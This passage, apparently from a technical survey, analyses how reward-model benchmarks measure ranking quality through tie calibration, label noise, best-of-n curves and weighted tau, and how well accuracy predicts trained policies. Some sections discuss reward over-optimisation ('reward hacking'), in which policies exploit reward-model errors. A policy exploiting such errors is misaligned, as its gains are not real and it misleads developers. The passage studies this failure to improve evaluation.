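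Their example has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, for an accuracy of 0.93. The second orders all nine untied pairs correctly but misses all six ties, for an accuracy of 0.60. Gamma ignores ties, so the second scorer has the higher gamma, 1.00 compared with 0.78.

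Which scorer is better depends on its use. If higher scores mean better responses, the scorer with an accuracy of 0.60 picks the best of the six responses, and the one with 0.93 picks the second-best. In reinforcement learning, though, the 0.60 scorer would push the policy towards some of the four equal responses for no reason, because it gives them different scores.

Most reward models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, so they would miss nearly every true tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration. The evaluator treats any two scores that differ by less than a threshold ε as tied, computes accuracy for every possible ε, and keeps the ε with the highest accuracy. In the example, the scorer with six different scores does best when scores one apart count as tied. It then gets three true ties right but wrongly ties two pairs it had ordered correctly, so its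 accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

The threshold comes from the test data and may not suit other data. For Chinese-to-English translation, the best thresholds for 2021 and 2022 differed greatly, perhaps because the share of tied pairs rose from 23% to 41%. Calibrated ties also don't form a consistent ranking. If three outputs score 1, 2 and 3, the threshold can tie 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 but not 1 with 3.

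The bigger problem for readers is that this accuracy has no fixed chance level. A scorer that gives every response the same score has an accuracy equal to the share of pairs that people tied, which was 0.534 in the 2022 German data. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports 0.429 on 2024 data for two control programs that don't use the translation. BLEU, an old measure of word overlap, got 0.431 on the same data. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) still uses tie-calibrated accuracy, and reports an average of 0.193 for a control program that uses only the source text. Most of the 2025 annotators graded on a scale from 0 to 100, which probably made ties rarer. So an accuracy of 0.5 would have been worse than that of a constant scorer in 2022 and far better in 2025.

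Reward-model benchmarks treat true ties in different ways. Frick and colleagues leave out Chatbot Arena votes in which the user called a tie, so a reward model isn't penalised for strongly preferring one of two equally good answers. RewardBench 2 has a subset of 102 prompts that test for this fault. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so there are seven right answers. The subset's score depends on both whether every right answer outscores every wrong one and whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

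Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.9. It passes the order check but fails the margin check, because the right answers' scores span 0.8 while the lowest of them is only 0.3 above "brown". Neither accuracy nor any version of tau can detect this failure, since they ignore the sizes of score differences. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader, scores 81.2 on this subset, while a language-model judge, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, scores 90.6.

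### Labels that are wrong at random

Now leave ties aside and suppose that annotators mislabel a share e of the pairs at random. A reward model with true accuracy A agrees with a label in two cases. Either both are right, which happens with probability A(1 − e), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − A)e. So

measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

measured tau = (1 − 2e) × tau

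If 20% of the labels are wrong, the measured tau is 0.6 times its true value. A reward model with a true accuracy of 0.90 has a measured accuracy of 0.74, a perfect one has 0.80, and one that guesses at random still has 0.50.

Random label errors don't change which of two reward models comes out ahead on average, but they shrink the difference between them by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. At e = 0.2, a true lead of 10 points becomes 6 points, and the evaluator needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to detect it. Frick and colleagues chose a large set of votes partly to reduce the effect of noise in single labels. More votes reduce the random scatter of the result, but they don't change the factor 1 − 2e.

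An evaluator who knows e can undo the shrinkage:

A = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

The highest accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes was 68.6%. If a fifth of those votes were wrong, the true accuracy would be 81%. But the data include only one vote per pair, so we can't tell how many were wrong.

### Errors gather in close pairs

Real label errors are not spread evenly, because people find it harder to choose between responses of similar quality. The Bradley-Terry model from the first section gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the labels follow its formula, even a perfect reward model disagrees with many of them when the quality gap is small. The last column is for a reward model that gets 90% of pairs right at every gap:

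| Difference in true reward | Labels that favour the worse response | Perfect model measures | 90% accurate model measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

A benchmark made of close pairs overstates a reward model's faults. At a difference of 0.5, even a perfect model seems to get 38% of the pairs wrong. Some of the labels that contradict its ranking aren't mistakes, since people can disagree about which response is better, but they lower the score just as much.

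The last column of the table rises from 0.60 to 0.86 as the quality gap grows, even though the model is equally good at every gap. A rising curve of accuracy against the quality gap may therefore reflect the labels more than the reward model. Unreliable labels also make a falling curve stronger evidence of a systematic fault, because on their own they would make the curve rise.

Uneven label errors can even reverse a comparison. The second section had a reward model that put the ten worst of 100 responses first and another that made random errors. Suppose a test has equal numbers of pairs 10 and 50 places apart, and annotators mislabel 30% of the close pairs and 2% of the distant ones:

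| Reward model | True accuracy, 10 apart | True accuracy, 50 apart | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worst put first | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random error | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The model that puts the ten worst first loses its lead because it is better on close pairs, where the labels are least reliable.

One way to handle unreliable labels is to drop close pairs, as the translation competition did for some years when its labels came from crowd workers. Another is to give close pairs less weight. For every two translations of the same text, DiIanni and Deutsch compute the difference in the scorer's scores and the difference in the human scores, then correlate these differences over all texts. Two translations that differ by one minor error then affect the result less than two that differ by a major error, whereas tau and tie-calibrated accuracy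 count both pairs equally.

They tested this by adding random noise to human scores and comparing the noisy scores with the originals. Their correlation fell more slowly than tie-calibrated accuracy as the noise grew, but a single extreme score distorted it more. It also changed less when they added a constant to all the scores of one translation system. They consider this an advantage, but an evaluator looking for a group offset would want a measure that changes more.

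*Soft pairwise accuracy*, which Thompson and colleagues designed for comparing whole translation systems, also reduces the effect of close calls. It credits a scorer for being about as certain of each difference as the human data warrant, with certainty measured by a statistical test. When Lavie and colleagues switched to it from ordinary pairwise accuracy, the scores barely changed, but the number of statistically distinct ranks rose from 10 to 20.

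### How often annotators agree

Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of e. If two people label the same pair and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, they agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

If two annotators each mislabel pairs independently with probability e = 0.2, they agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A perfect reward model would match either annotator's labels 80% of the time, so a reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

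*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) measured agreement among experts who mark and grade each error in a translation. It took one set of expert labels as the truth and scored the other experts against it with tie-calibrated accuracy. On English-to-German translations from 2022 and 2023, the other experts scored between 47% and 61%. An automatic program, MetricX-23-QE-XXL, scored 58% on the 2022 data and 63% on the 2023 data.

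These rates count ties as a third possible answer, so they don't fit the formula for two-way labels. They also don't prove that the program judges translations better than people do. Proietti and colleagues note that tie calibration favours continuous scores, while people give coarse grades. The program may also have learned the habits of the particular experts whose labels are treated as correct. The 2023 German comparison used only 145 source texts. DiIanni and Deutsch found that second and third rounds of human labels ranked fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy but first and second under their own correlation measure, so the choice of measure accounts for part of the humans' low ranking.

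People agree much more when the standard is explicit. Human judges reached 88% on IF-RewardBench, though reviewers had already removed the ambiguous pairs. Malik and colleagues similarly used two language models to filter their factual questions. They discarded about 30% of the questions because the models disagreed about which of the four responses was most accurate. Such filters make labels more reliable, but they probably also remove many of the close pairs, and they can't catch mistakes that both judges make.

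### Too few prompts

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. If a reward model ranks n responses at random, the standard deviation of tau is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For five responses, this gives the standard deviation of 0.41 from the first section. Averaging over m prompts divides it by √m, which gives 0.041 for 100 prompts and 0.013 for 1,000. An average tau of 0.05 could easily occur by chance with 100 prompts, but this would be very unlikely with 1,000.

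Counting pairs instead of prompts makes a result look more certain than it is, because pairs from one list are not independent. For a model that ranks at random, we can work out how many independent pairs would give an equally precise accuracy:

| Responses in the list | Pairs | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 32 | 496 | 65 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 217 |

The same problem affects Frick and colleagues' correctness data, which has five pairs from each of 2,555 prompts. For a reward model that gets 60% of pairs right, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points if all the pairs were independent, and 1.0 point if the model always got a prompt's five pairs all right or all wrong. The actual standard error is somewhere between these. The questions were also drawn separately for each of four language models from the same tests, so one question may appear several times.

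Resampling by prompt gives a reliable estimate of the score's uncertainty. The evaluator randomly draws as many prompts as the benchmark contains, allowing repeats and keeping all the pairs for each prompt drawn. The evaluator then computes the score, repeats the procedure perhaps a thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. If the same question occurs under several prompts, the evaluator should draw questions instead.

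To compare two reward models, an evaluator can repeatedly swap their results on a random half of the prompts and count how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the original one. Lavie and colleagues use a test of this kind with 1,000 repetitions. They then go down the list of scorers, starting a new rank at the first one that differs significantly from any scorer in the current rank. They note that two scorers can land in different ranks even though the test finds no significant difference between them.

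### Telling noise from a systematic error

More prompts reduce sampling error, and more labels per pair reduce label error, but neither removes a reward model's own systematic errors. Suppose each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the evaluator uses the majority label:

| Labels per pair | Majority is wrong | True accuracy 1.00 measures | True accuracy 0.90 measures | True accuracy 0.10 measures |
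|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The last column could represent a reward model with a large length bonus, tested only on pairs in which the worse response is longer. Random label errors pull every score towards 0.5, so they lower the measured accuracy of a model that is mostly right and raise it for one that is mostly wrong. Because this model is mostly wrong on these pairs, better labels lower its measured accuracy.

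If annotators are right more than half the time, random label errors can't push accuracy below 0.5 or tau below zero. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B got a tau-b of −0.489 on instructions where the developer and the user often conflict, so random label errors could only have made its rankings look better than they were.

After splitting the pairs by a suspect feature, as in the last section, an evaluator can resample by prompt to get a range for the difference in accuracy between the parts. If the range excludes zero, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. Less reliable labels in one part could also produce a difference, and the evaluator can check for this by collecting several labels for each of a few hundred pairs in each part.

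Repeated labels help only if the annotators make different mistakes. If most of them favour longer answers, a majority of five annotators will choose a longer but worse response more often than a single annotator will. The evaluator then needs labels from another source, such as a program that checks the answers.

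## Do errors at the top of the ranking count for more?

Errors at the top count for more when a developer uses the reward model to pick one response out of many, and their importance grows with the number of responses. Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau don't reflect this because they give every pair the same weight. Two extreme rankings of 100 responses, numbered from best to worst, show how much the quality of the pick can differ from the accuracy of the overall order.

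In the worst-first ranking, the reward model puts response 100 on top and orders the rest correctly:

100 1 2 3 … 99

Suppose a reward model ranks the worst of 100 responses first and puts the other 99 in the correct order. The misplaced response forms an inversion with each of the others, so 99 of the 4,950 pairs are inverted. Pairwise accuracy is 1 − 99/4,950, or 0.98, and Kendall's tau is 0.96, but best-of-100 selection returns the worst response.

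In the best-first ranking, the reward model puts response 1 on top and reverses the rest:

1 100 99 98 … 2

Only the 99 pairs that include response 1 are right, so accuracy is 0.02 and tau is −0.96. Best-of-100 selection returns the best response.

With n responses, n − 1 of the n(n−1)/2 pairs include the top-ranked one, which is a fraction of 2/n. The worst-first ranking gets only those pairs wrong and the best-first ranking gets only those pairs right, so their accuracies are 1 − 2/n and 2/n. With four responses, both accuracies are 0.5, so a reward model that picks the worst of the four can get the same accuracy and tau as one that picks the best.

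### Small draws rarely reach the top

The verdict changes if the developer draws fewer than 100 responses. A random draw of k includes response 100 with chance k/100. In the worst-first ranking, that response wins whenever it is in the draw. Otherwise the reward model returns the best of k responses from the other 99, whose average place in the true order is 100/(k+1). Putting the two cases together, the average true place of the pick is

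(100 − k)/(k + 1) + k

The best-first ranking is the same ranking with the true order turned upside down, so its average is 101 minus this number.

| Responses drawn | Worst-first: average place of pick | Best-first: average place of pick | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 34.7 | 66.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 23.2 | 77.8 | 20.2 |
| 9 | 18.1 | 82.9 | 10.1 |
| 32 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 3.1 |
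| 64 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-first ranking gives better picks on average with up to 49 draws, as its high accuracy suggests, but the best-first ranking gives better picks with 50 or more. The worst-first ranking's average pick is best with nine draws and gets worse with each additional one.

A larger error at the top of the ranking shows up with fewer draws. The reward model in the second section ranked the ten worst of 100 responses first. Two draws include at least one of those ten 19% of the time, eight draws 58%, and 32 draws 98%.

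*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two reward models differ only in the quality of the responses they score highest, a fraction δ of the total. With N independent draws, the average quality of their picks can differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)^N times the full range of quality. If δ is 1%, that limit is 4% of the range for four draws and 47% for 64. A fault in the top 1% therefore hardly matters to someone who draws four responses, and a test with four responses per prompt is unlikely to find it.

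### What pairwise accuracy does predict

Pairwise accuracy settles whether a second draw helps. Suppose each response is either right or wrong, the policy gets a share p right, and the reward model scores the right response higher in a share a of mixed pairs. One draw is right with probability p. With two draws, the pick is right if both responses are right, or if one is and the reward model prefers it:

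p² + 2p(1−p)a

Subtracting p leaves a gain of p(1−p)(2a − 1), which is positive exactly when a is above one half. The factor 2a − 1 is tau on the mixed pairs.

With many draws, the pick depends on whether the highest score among the right responses beats the highest among the wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for normally distributed scores. If right responses have the higher mean but wrong ones have the larger spread, selection improves at first and then gets worse, until it almost always returns a wrong response. They estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at about

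n* = exp((μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²))

draws, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right (r) and wrong (w) responses. Let the right responses have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let the wrong ones have mean 0. If the wrong ones have a standard deviation of 1.25, accuracy is 73% and n* is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, accuracy is 71% and n* is about 7. The formula is crude for such small numbers, but a two-point drop in accuracy can clearly hide a very large change in how many draws are safe.

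Random error doesn't always cause this harm. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad responses, drawing more responses never hurts. If extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, selecting from very many responses is no better than picking at random. It can be even worse if the reward model is least reliable on bad responses, because the highest scores then tend to go to bad responses whose errors happened to raise their scores. One of their simulations showed a clear decline even though the rank accuracy was 0.828.

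An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) needs only three possible responses:

| Response | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| z₂ | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| z₃ | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model orders only one of the three pairs correctly. But z₃ is so rare that accuracy is 92% on pairs of different responses drawn from the policy. The average quality of the response it picks is 0.74 with one draw, 0.84 with four, and 0.66 with 32.

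### Curves that rise and fall

Researchers call this decline reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and they noticed it well before the current benchmarks existed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reprints well-known curves by Gao and colleagues, who compared the score of the reward model in use with that of a separate reference model. The two scores diverged as optimisation grew stronger, in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds that ordinary best-of-n selection gets better and then worse as n grows.

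Frick and colleagues built a test for this into their benchmark, PPE. From the 32 responses to each prompt, they draw random sets of K, take the response the reward model scores highest in each set, and check whether it is correct. Repeating this for every K from 1 to 32 gives a best-of-K curve. An ideal reward model's curve can only rise, since a larger set is more likely to contain a correct response, but many of the real curves for coding problems turn down as K grows.

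They report both the highest point of each curve and its end at K = 32. On responses by Claude 3 Haiku, averaged over the five subjects, InternLM2-7B-Reward peaks at 56.5% and ends at 46.2%, while Athene-RM-70B peaks at 63.3% and ends at 60.5%. A small drop is weak evidence of a real decline, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly due to chance.

Gui and colleagues reanalysed these data with a stricter test. For 13 reward models and five subjects, they compared the four top-scoring responses out of 32 with the average response. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four were right at least as often as the average. The six exceptions were all in coding. Four of them had clear declines, shown here beside two figures from Frick and colleagues. The five-pair accuracy is the one from the third section, and the AUC uses all responses, with scores rescaled within each prompt:

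| Reward model, coding problems | Five-pair accuracy | AUC | Best number of draws | Loss from there to 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | – | 0.40 | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.44 | 0.46 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Eurus-RM-7B | – | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |

The pattern fits the formula for the second draw. Eurus orders slightly more than half of the pairs correctly, so a second draw helps, but errors at the top of its ranking make the results worse with further draws. The other three models order close to half of the pairs correctly, or fewer, and their results get worse from the start. A developer would do better to take a single response than to use any of those three.

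These results also weaken the case for testing the top of the ranking separately. Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half, used one half to choose a limit on the number of draws, and checked on the other half whether the limit helped. The limit clearly helped in nine of 130 cases. The quality of the top four responses predicted those cases with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for plain rank accuracy, and the difference could easily be chance. When a real reward model puts bad responses at the top, its overall order usually seems to be bad too. No ranking they found was as lopsided as the worst-first ranking, although a pool of 32 responses would rarely reveal a fault confined to the top 1%.

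They looked further up the ranking with 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. A Tulu 3 reward model that saw both question and answer had a rank accuracy of 0.74, and choosing its top-scored answer showed no clear decline as the number of draws grew. When the model saw only the answers, its rank accuracy was 0.58, still better than chance, but the 1% of answers it ranked highest were right less often than average. Choosing its top-scored answer worked best with four draws and was six points worse with 256. The missing question may not be the cause, because the decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question.

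A developer whose reward model has this fault can draw fewer responses. On the six bad combinations, the limits that Gui and colleagues chose raised correctness by about nine points compared with always drawing 32 responses. Setting such a limit requires labelled responses. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't use labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct responses, which is false for a reward model like Starling-RM-7B-Alpha on code. Gui and colleagues tried another signal that needs no labels, the spread of the top scores, but it predicted the harmful cases worse than chance.

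### How far down does the top go?

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, and that ranking the high-quality responses well is enough to guide reinforcement learning. One of its test cases is a reward model that reverses the order of the worst responses and gets everything else right. Reversing either the worst half or the best half puts about a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, so accuracy is about 0.75 in both cases. But best-of-eight selection returns a response that beats 89% of the others on average when the worst half is reversed, and only 61% when the best half is reversed.

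That supports the argument, but the best-first ranking shows its limit. There the reward model ranks the best response correctly but gets the order of all the others wrong, and with nine draws its average pick is in 83rd place. For selection from k responses, the part of the ranking that matters is roughly the top 1/k. Someone who draws four responses needs a good order over much of the list, and pairwise accuracy is a reasonable guide to that. Reinforcement learning has no fixed k and also depends on the sizes of the scores, so a less accurate reward model can be better for training.

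### Measures that weight the top

Several measures give the top more weight than accuracy and tau do:

- Best-of-n accuracy, which RewardBench 2 uses, is the share of prompts for which the top-scoring response is truly the best.
- Mean reciprocal rank takes 1 divided by the position of the truly best response in the model's ranking, and averages this over prompts.
- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives every response a grade, divides the grade at position i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the results, and divides by the total for the perfect order. Evaluators often stop at the first ten positions.
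- Weighted tau is Kendall's tau with a weight for each pair. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, gives an item in place r the weight 1/r and adds the weights of the two items. He computes the result once with places from one ranking and once with places from the other, then averages the two.

For NDCG, let the grades run from 99 for the best response down to 0 for the worst. The two rankings then score as follows:

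| Measure | Worst-first | Best-first | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Tau | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Best-of-100 accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 1 | 0.05 |
| NDCG, all positions | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| NDCG, first ten positions | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Weighted tau (Vigna) | 0.79 | −0.60 | 0 |

Only best-of-100 accuracy and reciprocal rank put the best-first ranking ahead. Under best-of-n accuracy, returning the second-best response scores the same as returning the worst. Reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the best response, so it gives the worst-first ranking 0.50, the same score it would give if the second-best response had taken the top place.

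NDCG takes the quality of every response into account, but its scale is easy to misread because poor rankings can still score high. Here, a random order gets 0.84 and a completely reversed list gets 0.69. The scores also depend heavily on the grades. If the best response has grade 1 and all others have 0, the ranking that puts the best response first scores 1 and the other scores 0.63.

Vigna's measure, weighted tau, came out of a comparison of ways to score the importance of about four million Wikipedia articles. Closeness and harmonic centrality had a tau of 0.92, the highest of any pair, but harmonic centrality put the United States and the United Kingdom at the top, while closeness put Kharqan Rural District there. The two scores agreed almost exactly on 89% of the articles, but closeness also gave very high scores to some nearly isolated ones. This is close to the worst-first ranking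 on a huge scale, and the weighted tau for the pair was 0.28.

Weighted tau depends on which order sets the weights. If the weights are based on places in the true order, the worst-first ranking scores 0.98, because the misplaced response is last in that order and gets almost no weight. If they are based on places in the model's order, it scores 0.60. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a steeper version to compare whole language models. It gives place r a weight of 1/r² and multiplies the weights of each pair instead of adding them. Under that version the worst-first ranking scores 0.9996 with true places and −0.60 with the model's. Vigna had warned that, with multiplication, exchanging the first and last items barely changes the score. For a reward model that will pick answers, the weights should come at least partly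 from the model's own ranking, because a bad response does harm when the model ranks it at the top.

A developer who knows how many responses the system will draw can use the best-of-K curve instead of choosing among these formulas. The curve gives the average quality of the response the reward model picks from K candidates, and one labelled pool of responses per prompt is enough to compute it for every K up to the size of the pool.

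### Picking the best report and ordering them all

Few benchmarks score the same reward models on both the top pick and the whole order. DeepResearch RewardBench does so for 19 reward models and language-model judges, using groups of three and four reports. Liu and colleagues conclude that reproducing the full order is considerably harder than picking the best report. Part of this difference arises because guessing also does worse on the full order. To remove this effect, the fourth column below includes only the groups of three where the judge picked the best report, and shows how often the other two were in the right order.

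| Judge | Best of three | Exact order of three | Other two right, if best is right | Best of four | Exact order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 17% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91% | 70% | 77% | 81% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 85% | 67% | 79% | 79% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 70% | 54% | 77% | 73% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 48% | 72% | 67% | 30% |
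| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 47% | 78% | 58% | 33% |
| pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B | 19% | 7% | 38% | 30% | 0% |

Compared with guessing, the good judges do at least as well at ordering all three reports as at picking the best one. Gemini-2.5-Flash picks the best report 2.7 times as often as guessing would and gets the exact order 4.2 times as often. GPT-4.1 picks the best report much less often than Gemini, but when it does, it orders the other two as well as Gemini does.

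Gemini's mistakes lie mostly below the top of the ranking. It ordered all three reports correctly in 70% of the groups of three, and in another 21% it picked the best report but reversed the other two. Each pair that includes the best report is therefore right in at least 91% of groups, while the pair of lesser reports is right in 70% to 79%. A plain average over all pairs would understate how well Gemini selects the best report. Differences in quality may explain this pattern of mistakes, if the best report in a group tends to stand out more than the others do.

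Gemini and Qwen3 pick the best of four reports almost equally often, but Qwen3 gets the exact order about twice as often. That difference is ten groups out of only 33, so its size is uncertain. A developer who trains on the full ranking might have reason to prefer Qwen3, but one who keeps only the top report would have little.

Gemini, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 saw all the reports in a group together. When Liu and colleagues had language models score each report separately instead, accuracy fell by 25 to 28 points on average, depending on the size of the group. The models gave most reports an 80 or an 85, so there was often a tie for the top score and no single best report to pick.

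## Do the measures predict how a trained model turns out?

Both measures predict the results of best-of-n selection fairly well and those of reinforcement learning only roughly. Some failures come from testing the wrong pairs, which evaluators can correct. Others come from the sizes of the scores or from which responses the policy tends to write, and a measure that uses only the order of the scores can't detect those.

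### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 105,000 preference pairs. They flipped a different share of the labels for each, so the ten differ mainly in how much random error they learned. Each model took a turn as the ground truth, with the other nine treated as imperfect versions of it, which made 90 combinations.

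For each combination, Wen and colleagues improved the same policy twice, once with the imperfect reward model and once with the true one. They then compared the gains:

share of the gain kept = (J_imperfect − J_start) / (J_true − J_start)

where J is the policy's average true reward. A policy that starts at 2 and reaches 5 with the true reward but 4.4 with the imperfect one keeps 80% of the gain. They did this with best-of-1,280 selection and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. RewardBench supplied the pairs for measuring accuracy and the prompts for the policy.

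Kendall's tau between a reward model's accuracy and the share of the gain kept was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. By the identity from the first section, the more accurate of two reward models gave the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% of the time under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still gave considerably different policies.

The PPO figures are also unstable. In a separate series of experiments, Wen and colleagues varied the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Spearman's correlation, an ordinary correlation computed on ranks, was 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one. But their main experiment, also without a penalty, gave 0.61, so part of the variation is probably noise.

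Random label flips favour accuracy as a predictor because they damage the whole ranking roughly evenly. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different amounts of data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results less well than it did for reward models that differed in size but were trained on the same data.

One of their results shows a limit that better test data can't remove. If the true and the imperfect reward model trade places, accuracy and tau stay the same, because a pair that the two models order differently is an inversion whichever of them is right. But the share of the gain kept changes, and neither measure can predict that change.

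### How much of a gain is real

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply if a score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let σ_r² be the variance of the true reward and σ² the variance of the noise. When optimisation raises a policy's average score, the true reward rises by a fixed share of that increase:

real share = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

They computed the link to accuracy numerically, but under these assumptions it has an exact form:

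real share = sin²(π × tau / 2), where tau = 2A − 1

| Accuracy | Tau | Share of the score increase that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 90% |

The experiments only partly fit the formula, which implies that more optimisation never lowers the true reward and that a developer can use accuracy to decide how far to discount a rising score. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels served as the truth, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection grew stronger. When the one trained with 15% of labels flipped served as the truth, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly all the other reward models, although some of the accuracies were similar.

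### Reward models in actual use

Public reward models differ in their training data, their size and the language model they started from, so comparing them is a harder test of accuracy. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection, using responses by the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to prompts from seven tests of subjects such as maths, code and factual knowledge. The average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average test result. The correlation was this high partly because the reward models ranged from poor to excellent.

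They then trained the same language model using PPO with each of 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Poor reward models gave poor results, but the decent ones all led to similar policies, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Those policies did about as well as a version of the language model that was trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, and averaged 60.3.

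This levelling-off has two qualifications. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best policy saved during training runs with several settings, which hides any later decline. A developer who trains once and keeps the final version might see larger differences. The result also holds only for reward models that suit the policy. Reward models built on a different line of language models from the policy gave much worse results, even when they were among the top scorers on the benchmark. So did some whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

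*R-Align* (2026) reports a sharper contrast between two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. When each was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs. In separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This single comparison can't show how common such cases are, but it shows that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies.

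### Choosing better pairs

Wen and colleagues looked for a test that would predict the outcome better. They drew five responses to each prompt, scored the reward models' rankings with several measures, and computed Spearman's correlation between each measure and the share of the gain kept:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
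| Quality of the top-scored of five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, five responses | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |

Without ties, the top two rows would be identical. Wen and colleagues average both measures over prompts, so tau = 2A − 1 would still hold for the averages. Both measures would then rank the reward models in the same order, and Spearman's correlation depends only on that order. The small gap must come from ties, which Wen and colleagues describe as rare and handle with tau-b, or from a difference in how they computed the two rows. The gap is smaller than the variation between their random test sets, so it gives no reason to prefer tau.

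The gain from using five responses per prompt instead of two comes from a more precise estimate, because each prompt supplies ten pairs instead of one. The quantity being estimated stays the same, since a random pair has the same expected accuracy whether it comes from a list of two or a list of five. When Wen and colleagues kept enlarging the test set, the correlation approached a ceiling, so sampling noise doesn't account for the remaining errors in prediction.

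Chatterjee's ξ, a recent rank correlation, did best by a small margin, but it would be a risky choice. It adds up the sizes of the jumps in the reward model's ranks between neighbours in the true order. A completely reversed ranking has jumps of the same size as a perfect one, so both get the same value. This did no harm here because none of the ten reward models was close to reversed.

More responses per prompt also require more labeling. With the total number of responses fixed, longer lists generally predicted better than more prompts, partly because they produce more pairs. For example, 5,000 responses make 2,500 pairs at two per prompt and 10,000 at five. Wen and colleagues then fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who sometimes chose wrongly. Longer lists still helped under best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded, and they made little difference under PPO.

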